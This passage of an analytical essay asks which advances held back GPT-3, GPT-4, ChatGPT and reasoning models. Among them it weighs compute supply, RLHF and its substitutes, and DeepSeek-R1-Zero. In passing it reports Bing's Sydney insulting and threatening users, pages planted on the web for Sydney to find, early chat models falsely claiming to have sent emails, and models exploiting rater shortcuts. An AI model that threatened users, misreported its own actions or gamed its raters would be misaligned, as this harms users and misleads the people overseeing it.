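| Last of 2018 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 28% | 0.4% |
| First of 2020 | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 11% | 0.2% |
| Last of 2020 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 5% | 0.1% |
| Second of 2022 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 1.4% | 0.02% |

The estimate that enough chips were available around 2020 is right if one company could have obtained 5% to 11% of the supply. In its forecasts for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that a company could get 10% to 40%, and applying that share to GPT-4 would put the date between late 2018 and mid-2020. But if OpenAI could realistically get no more than 1.4%, the chips became available only in 2022 and there was no gap. The data also leave out the chips Google makes for itself, so Google might have had enough sooner.

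A laboratory willing to buy a tenth of the world's Nvidia AI chips could have trained GPT-4 about two years before one willing to buy a seventieth. Spending more can partly replace waiting, so any date for when enough compute became available depends on how much we assume a laboratory would have spent.

GPT-4 used about 64 times as much compute as GPT-3, but the stock of Nvidia chips grew only about eightfold between early 2020 and the second quarter of 2022. The remaining factor of about eight had to come from a larger share of the chips, a longer training run or better use of each chip.

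### The case that belief was the missing prerequisite

There were enough chips to train GPT-3 long before anyone did. In the first quarter of 2018, training it in 95 days would have needed 1.7% of the stock of Nvidia chips, close to the share that GPT-4 used in 2022. No laboratory attempted a run that large for about two years. OpenAI spent part of that time on GPT-1 and GPT-2, which gave it reasons to go further. But rival developers had the transformer, the general finding about loss and, in some cases, plenty of money. Their published models give no sign that they thought a much larger one would be worth the cost.

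Before GPT-3, no other developer had published a transformer with more than 17 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues list four much larger ones that came afterwards.

| Model | Developer | Paper | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| LaMDA | Google | 2022 | 137 billion | 168 billion |
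| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion |

Microsoft's models grew from 17 billion parameters to 530 billion in about two years, while the stock of Nvidia chips grew roughly sixfold. AI21 Labs, a start-up, built a model 2% larger than GPT-3. Three of the four models used about as much text as GPT-3 had, which suggests that their developers were following OpenAI's example and advice more than their own measurements. Baidu, whose researchers had published the general finding about scaling in 2017, built none of the four.

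This is good evidence that GPT-3 changed what other laboratories were prepared to do, but weaker evidence about what they had believed before. A laboratory could have expected scaling to work and still preferred to let another pay for the first test. Nvidia began shipping a faster chip in 2020, so some developers may have been waiting for better hardware. Some large models may also have stayed private for a year or more.

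Training GPT-3 would also have required less confidence over time. At a constant share of the chips, the run would have become cheaper every year, so somebody less confident than OpenAI would eventually have tried it. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that such a model would have arrived within a few years whoever built it. If so, OpenAI's belief wasn't necessary, but it could still have determined when the model arrived.

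### What each part gated

| Part | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable loss | Not the gate | Not the gate |
| Scaling recipe | Not the gate, though a better one would have saved about 4 to 7 months of compute growth | Probably no effect from having a better one in 2020 |
| Engineering | Necessary, but probably ready | Necessary, and may have had little slack |
| Willingness to pay | Probably the gate | Probably the gate, jointly with the supply of chips |

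The entry on GPT-4's engineering is uncertain because OpenAI has published almost nothing about it. A reasonable guess is that GPT-3 would have arrived 6 to 12 months earlier if OpenAI had had the money and conviction ready when GPT-2 came out in February 2019. OpenAI would still have had to obtain the cluster, prepare the text and train the model.

Developers in 2025 and 2026 still rely on predictable loss, but they have moved away from training on 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers therefore train smaller models for longer.

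Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Running a 70-billion-parameter model for 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute needed to train it by Hoffmann's rule. By Hoffmann's loss formula, a 35-billion-parameter model trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens would perform just as well. Training the smaller model takes 30% more compute, but training and running it together take about a quarter less. The recipe has changed to roughly 100 tokens per parameter, but developers can still derive it from the 2022 formula.

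Researchers are also still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Hoffmann's exponents but lets shortages of parameters and text interact, as they do in Kaplan's version. On one full set of training runs, this cut the prediction error for larger models by about two-thirds. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested laws fitted only to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, Hoffmann's form explained an average of 78% of the variation in loss, and Kaplan's explained 50%. A developer who plans to train a small model for a long time therefore needs test runs at several ratios.

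The engineering and the spending have grown far beyond GPT-4's. Lee estimates that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. Newer recipes also have to specify things that neither rule was designed to cover, for example how many experts to use in a mixture-of-experts model and how much compute to use for reinforcement learning after pre-training.

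## Whether RLHF gated chat assistants and reasoning models

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method now called RLHF in June 2017, the same month that a team at Google published the transformer. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, 65 months later. This long gap suggests that something other than the invention of RLHF delayed ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT needed RLHF.

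The first milestone is the public release of a general chat assistant that goes on to attract 100 million monthly users. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had that many users by January 2023. The definition includes a user count because simple chatbots had existed for decades. The second milestone is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

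### How RLHF works

Developers usually apply RLHF to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. They first train the reward model on people's comparisons of its answers, then train the language model to score well. The reward model's scores predict people's choices. If answers A and B have scores a and b:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.

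To train the language model on these scores, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. A language model trained for too long against an imperfect reward model will start producing answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × ln(p / p₀)

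Here p is the probability that the model now gives this answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the answer has become 148 times as likely, the penalty is 0.5.

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model good answers to imitate. With RLHF, it also learns from its own bad answers, and people only have to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one.

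### From backflips to instructions

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a formula for a good one. They used about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

Applying RLHF to language was harder. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that he tried the method on LSTM language models in mid-2017, with help from his OpenAI colleague Alec Radford, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI didn't complete its first one until 2019, after a larger team under Geoffrey Irving had built the software for it alongside the work on GPT-2.

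The graph therefore needs an arrow from pre-trained transformers to RLHF for language. If the 2017 paper had come out six months sooner, the researchers would probably just have waited longer for a language model worth training with RLHF.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, but the model learned mainly to copy whole sentences from the articles. The raters seem to have used copying as a quick sign of accuracy, because copied sentences are rarely false.

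Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their raters more closely and got much better results in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Christiano considered the method close to ready for products at that point.

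*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended RLHF from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Its models, called InstructGPT, learned from about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the models' attempts. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* argued that, given the difference in size, this result should interest even researchers who cared only about capabilities.

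The comparison with GPT-3 is less useful for judging RLHF, because the small model had both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and GPT-3 had neither. The paper's comparisons between models of the same size are fairer. In those, raters still preferred the RLHF models to the supervised ones, but by a smaller margin. Compute was not much of an obstacle, because the reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

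### What ChatGPT was waiting for

John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California. In May 2024, he described ChatGPT's history to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Some of the dates below come from that account.

| Advance | Date |
|---|---|
| RLHF for simulated robots and games | June 2017 |
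| RLHF for a language model | September 2019 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 |
| RLHF for summaries | September 2020 |
| RLHF for instructions, in OpenAI's paid service | January 2022 |
| GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT | Early 2022 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 |

OpenAI had a working version of RLHF for language more than a year before it had GPT-3.5. Even the instruction-following version was available to customers by the time GPT-3.5 finished training, so having RLHF six months sooner would not have let the team start on GPT-3.5 any earlier.

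Schulman's team then spent most of 2022 on the chat assistant, which grew out of WebGPT, an earlier project in which a model answered questions by searching the web. The team let friends and family use the assistant while considering a public release. GPT-4 finished training in August, and Schulman told Patel that people at OpenAI then forgot about chat for a while. Later they combined the chat data with the instruction data and developed the chat model further.

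Chat should probably be its own node in the graph. Schulman found "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" a poorly defined task, which confused both the model and the people labelling its answers. For chat, people already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so both the labels and the model's behavior were more consistent. Early versions claimed to have sent emails or to be able to call a taxi, but roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to mostly fix this.

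If OpenAI had been able to use RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions in early 2021, somebody might have thought of putting it in a free chat window that year. But GPT-3 was considerably weaker than GPT-3.5, especially at writing code, and it isn't clear that 100 million people would have used it.

### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

By early 2023, some people concerned about AI risk thought RLHF had sped up dangerous AI by making language models profitable. Christiano had spent years working on RLHF to make AI safer, and he wrote his essay partly to answer these critics. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed with him in the comments.

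Christiano thought RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He expected that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He thought it succeeded mostly because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, it was easy to try, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought somebody would certainly have developed RLHF eventually. He reasoned that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

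Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought that supervised training would have taken much more work and given developers less control, particularly over offensive or controversial remarks, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He rejected the idea that someone else would soon have done the same, because no other capabilities-focused lab had started its own RLHF work since GPT-3, except Anthropic, which he did not count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also doubted that Schulman was an independent case, because Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it would speed up commercialisation.

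Some of Habryka's argument holds up. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which gave rivals even longer to act. DeepMind trained a chat assistant called Sparrow on human preferences in 2022. But Irving had moved there from OpenAI and helped write the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

His claim that RLHF was the only substantial difference is weaker, since ChatGPT used a better underlying model than GPT-3. Others had also worked on the idea independently. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, by an MIT alumnus, mentions former labmates who had worked on a similar set-up. In 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, several of them at MIT, had trained a chatbot on signs of approval in people's replies, such as laughter and positive sentiment. They used existing conversations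 and much smaller models, so they were some way from building an assistant, but they had much of the idea before OpenAI published RLHF for language models.

Christiano and Habryka argued about how good the substitutes for RLHF were and how soon they would have arrived, which determines how much the field would have lost without RLHF. You could accept all of Habryka's claims about the substitutes and still conclude that having RLHF six months sooner would not have brought ChatGPT forward, because RLHF was ready before the other things ChatGPT needed.

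### Text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and Sydney

The best direct evidence available at the time came from two models that OpenAI sold to developers, both derived from GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that people had given the top score. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO, and released it a few days before ChatGPT.

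Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days said the big step was from the original GPT-3 to 002, and the gains from 002 to 003 were much less clear. Another had tried several times to get interesting dialogue from 002 and failed, but found ChatGPT better on the day it came out.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF. The step from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 included a better underlying model as well as supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI may have changed the data between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The supervised model also depended on human ratings, so comparing it with text-davinci-003 compares two ways of using human judgements. Some people call both of them RLHF, which makes the disagreement look larger than it was.

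text-davinci-002 had been available since about March 2022 without attracting anything like ChatGPT's audience. If it lacked only RLHF, you would expect text-davinci-003, which added RLHF, to have become popular. Instead, people noticed ChatGPT, which was free and needed no skill at writing prompts. But ChatGPT came out only days after text-davinci-003, so the earlier model hardly had time to become popular by itself.

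In February 2023, Habryka drew a new argument from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney and had insulted and threatened users. He cited a guess by Gwern that Microsoft had used supervised training instead of OpenAI's RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, the next best method had produced a chatbot too erratic to sell, so a sellable one had depended on RLHF.

Other commenters pointed out that Sydney also searched the web, and that users had planted pages for it to find. One thought that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither of those had been trained with RLHF either. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so its underlying model also differed from ChatGPT's.

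Schulman's later account further weakens Habryka's inference, because it shows that a model could behave like Sydney even after RLHF. OpenAI used its whole instruction-following system, including reinforcement learning, on the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. Schulman told Patel that these versions were sometimes amazing but also gave "pretty unhinged outputs".

A more cautious version of Habryka's argument is still defensible. One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but more to prevent terrible ones. Preventing terrible answers would matter a great deal to a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot, even if RLHF hardly changed average test scores.

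### The $10 billion and the four weeks

In the thread's two most often repeated numbers, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano first read the $10 billion as a claim about OpenAI's funding or valuation, and thought it unreasonable. Habryka said he meant all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. That made the increase 2% to 5%, and Christiano was probably happy to agree.

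Christiano then estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, human-level AI would have come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go to unusually ambitious projects and to intensify the race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF accounted for at least half of that, it would have brought human-level AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano had guessed that all his work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

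In a prerequisite graph, these estimates describe the arrows that lead from ChatGPT through investment and chips to a much later milestone. They provide no evidence about the arrow from RLHF to ChatGPT, because the amount of money ChatGPT attracted doesn't affect whether a lack of RLHF had been holding it back.

### What could have replaced RLHF

By the rule for substitutes, what matters is which alternatives OpenAI could have used in 2022, and how much longer they would have taken.

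| Method | Human comparisons or ratings | Separate reward model | Available to OpenAI by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on written answers | No | No | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generating many answers and keeping the one with the best score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct preference optimization | Yes | No | No, published in May 2023 |

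*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the case for supervised fine-tuning alone. The paper describes a language model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples with no RLHF. Raters judged the model's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. It concludes that most of what an assistant needs comes from pre-training.

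Style can mislead raters, though. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models on ChatGPT's answers. The models impressed raters at first, but more specific tests showed that they had copied ChatGPT's confident style without becoming much more accurate. LIMA's examples came mostly from people, but a preference test on short answers could overrate it in the same way.

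*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) made a more controlled comparison by using the same small model throughout. Adding PPO to supervised fine-tuning raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 by about ten percentage points. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of Meta's researchers preferred supervised training at the start of the project, but they found reinforcement learning very effective for its cost and eventually collected more than a million comparisons. So RLHF seems to improve an assistant noticeably, although supervised training provides most of the improvement.

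Other methods keep the human comparisons but drop PPO. In ranking-based fine-tuning, developers collect several answers to each prompt and rank them, then train the model either to imitate the best answer or to assign higher probability to the better ones. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used the second approach and got results comparable to PPO's on a test of helpful dialogue, with simpler software.

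Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes straight from comparisons to the language model. For each comparison, let w be the logarithm of how many times more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and l the same for the rejected answer. Training minimises:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β(w − l))))

This is the reward model's formula from earlier, with β times w and β times l in place of the scores. At the start, w and l are both zero, so the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the preferred answer 148 (e⁵) times as likely and leaving the rejected one unchanged cuts the loss to 0.47. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's beat them about 57% of the time. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) later found that well-tuned PPO did better than DPO across a range of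 tasks, including difficult programming problems.

DPO isn't a good substitute for RLHF when estimating when ChatGPT could have appeared without RLHF, because DPO came too late and depended on RLHF. DPO was derived from the same objective that OpenAI had used for RLHF on language models, with the same penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that work, DPO might have come later or not at all.

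OpenAI already had a better candidate. The best version of WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in December 2021, used no reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, had it write up to 64 answers to each question, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Doing this for millions of users would have been expensive, but OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model to imitate the best answers and then generated only one per question.

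Schulman told Patel that several rounds of training, with people editing the model's own answers each time, could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT, though not easily. He thought a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting text that it would not have produced itself.

Without RLHF, OpenAI would probably have reached ChatGPT by one of these routes with a delay of zero to six months. The longer delays assume that the company would have hesitated to release a less predictable model. So RLHF was probably not necessary for ChatGPT, and it very probably did not gate it. I would guess there is roughly an 85% chance that having RLHF six months sooner would not have changed ChatGPT's release date. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI could have reached 100 million users with an assistant built on GPT-3. If so, RLHF for instructions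 might have been the last thing missing in 2021.

### Whether a few people could have done it in 2018

Schulman has also made the much bolder claim that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay's *John Schulman* quotes him and credits the interview to Dwarkesh Patel. But the quotation seems to come from a different podcast episode, *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, since daily.dev's summary of that episode covers the same topics, including what it would have taken to build ChatGPT earlier. Schulman also mentions using GPT-5 Pro, so the interview must be at least a year later than the one with Patel.

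As support, Schulman pointed out that one person had written nanoGPT, a program for training language models, and that it runs on a single machine. But on one machine, nanoGPT reproduces only the smallest version of GPT-2, which falls far short of GPT-3.5.

Later models that come close to GPT-3.5 give a better idea of the compute required. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (2024), with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training in 95 days would require about 220 V100 chips for the smaller run and 2,450 for the larger one, if each chip ran at a third of its top speed in its faster mode.

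Either run would have taken at most about 1% of Nvidia's AI computing power at the end of 2018, so enough chips existed. But 220 chips would have been spread across 27 machines, and Phi-3-mini is a generous example because part of its training text came from larger language models that did not exist in 2018. Llama 2 was still clearly behind GPT-3.5 at writing code. A small team with a large budget could perhaps have done it if they had known exactly what to do.

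"Full hindsight" includes the scaling recipe, the choice of training text, the fine-tuning data and the confidence to pay for it. TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, which may well be right. But Schulman's claim is about having all that knowledge several years early, so it puts an upper limit on what the ideas could have gained together and provides very little evidence about RLHF alone. A team in 2018 that had RLHF without the rest would have been in Christiano's position in 2017, because it would have lacked a language model good enough to be worth improving with it.

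### What reasoning models took from RLHF

For reasoning models, the milestone is a laboratory's published result in which a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length solves at least half the questions on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI reached it in September 2024 with o1, which solved 74% of the 2024 questions on average. GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, solved 12%.

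Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a simple program can check it. Developers can check code by running it on test cases. Training on such problems therefore doesn't need people to compare answers or a reward model to predict their preferences. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely.

Schulman and colleagues published PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, in July 2017, and tested it on simulated robots and video games. The original RLHF paper had used other algorithms. In the graph, the arrow from PPO to reasoning models therefore bypasses RLHF. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, then simplified the algorithm in 2024. Its version, group relative policy optimization, collects a group of answers to the same question and calculates how far each one is above or below average:

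advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely.

Software and people are a stronger link. Training a language model by reinforcement learning requires software that switches between generating answers and updating a model spread over many chips. OpenAI had been building such software for RLHF since 2018. Schulman called instruction following OpenAI's "flagship RL effort" in 2022, so RLHF gave the company's reinforcement learning specialists years of practice on language models. But he told Patel that GPT-3 had made him and his team switch to language models, so they would probably have gained similar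 experience on other work without RLHF.

A separate line of work relied on answers that could be checked. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. They used no human preferences. Latent Space's interview with Ashvin Nair, a former OpenAI researcher, traces the company's path to o1 from Codex, its model for writing code. Code is easy to check, so that path would have needed RLHF less.

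### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI has not published a detailed account of how it trained o1, so the most useful evidence comes from DeepSeek. In January 2025, its researchers described R1-Zero, which they made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without supervised fine-tuning or human preferences. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning in the required format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its reasoning got longer without anyone showing it how to reason at length.

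R1-Zero would have met the milestone without RLHF, so by the deletion test RLHF is not necessary for a reasoning model. However, R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a final stage of reinforcement learning that included human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The case for an arrow from RLHF would be stronger if the milestone were a popular reasoning assistant instead of a test score.

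RLHF could also have helped R1-Zero indirectly, through its training data. By the time DeepSeek collected that data, the web contained many answers written by ChatGPT and similar assistants, and DeepSeek has acknowledged that some of them were included. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the pre-trained model sometimes checked its own work even before reinforcement learning. It may have learned this partly from assistants trained with RLHF, or simply from people who write out their working online. A laboratory could test this by repeating the experiment with a model trained only on text from before 2022.

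Similar experiments on other models need careful interpretation. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the mathematics score of one model in Alibaba's Qwen family by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did not work on other model families. Reinforcement learning may therefore bring out abilities that some models already have from pre-training, which would make pre-training an even more important prerequisite.

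At R1-Zero's starting success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts at a typical problem has a 93% chance of containing at least one right answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance would be under 2%. When every attempt is wrong, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing about which attempt was better. Researchers could start with easier problems, but to reach the AIME milestone they needed a model that was already fairly good at mathematics.

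The missing prerequisites before 2024 were therefore probably a good enough pre-trained model and the decision to spend heavily on training it this way. RLHF was already several years old. Developing it six months sooner would probably have brought o1 forward only if it had also brought forward the money that followed ChatGPT, and the lack of RLHF probably did not delay ChatGPT.

RLHF was almost certainly not necessary for reasoning models and probably did not gate them. R1-Zero shows that a reasoning model can be trained without RLHF, but it came four months after o1, so it is weaker evidence about timing. The main uncertainty is how much OpenAI's unpublished work on o1 relied on software and experience from RLHF. If OpenAI had needed to start from nothing in 2022, o1 might have come several months later, although starting RLHF earlier might still not have made o1 arrive any sooner.
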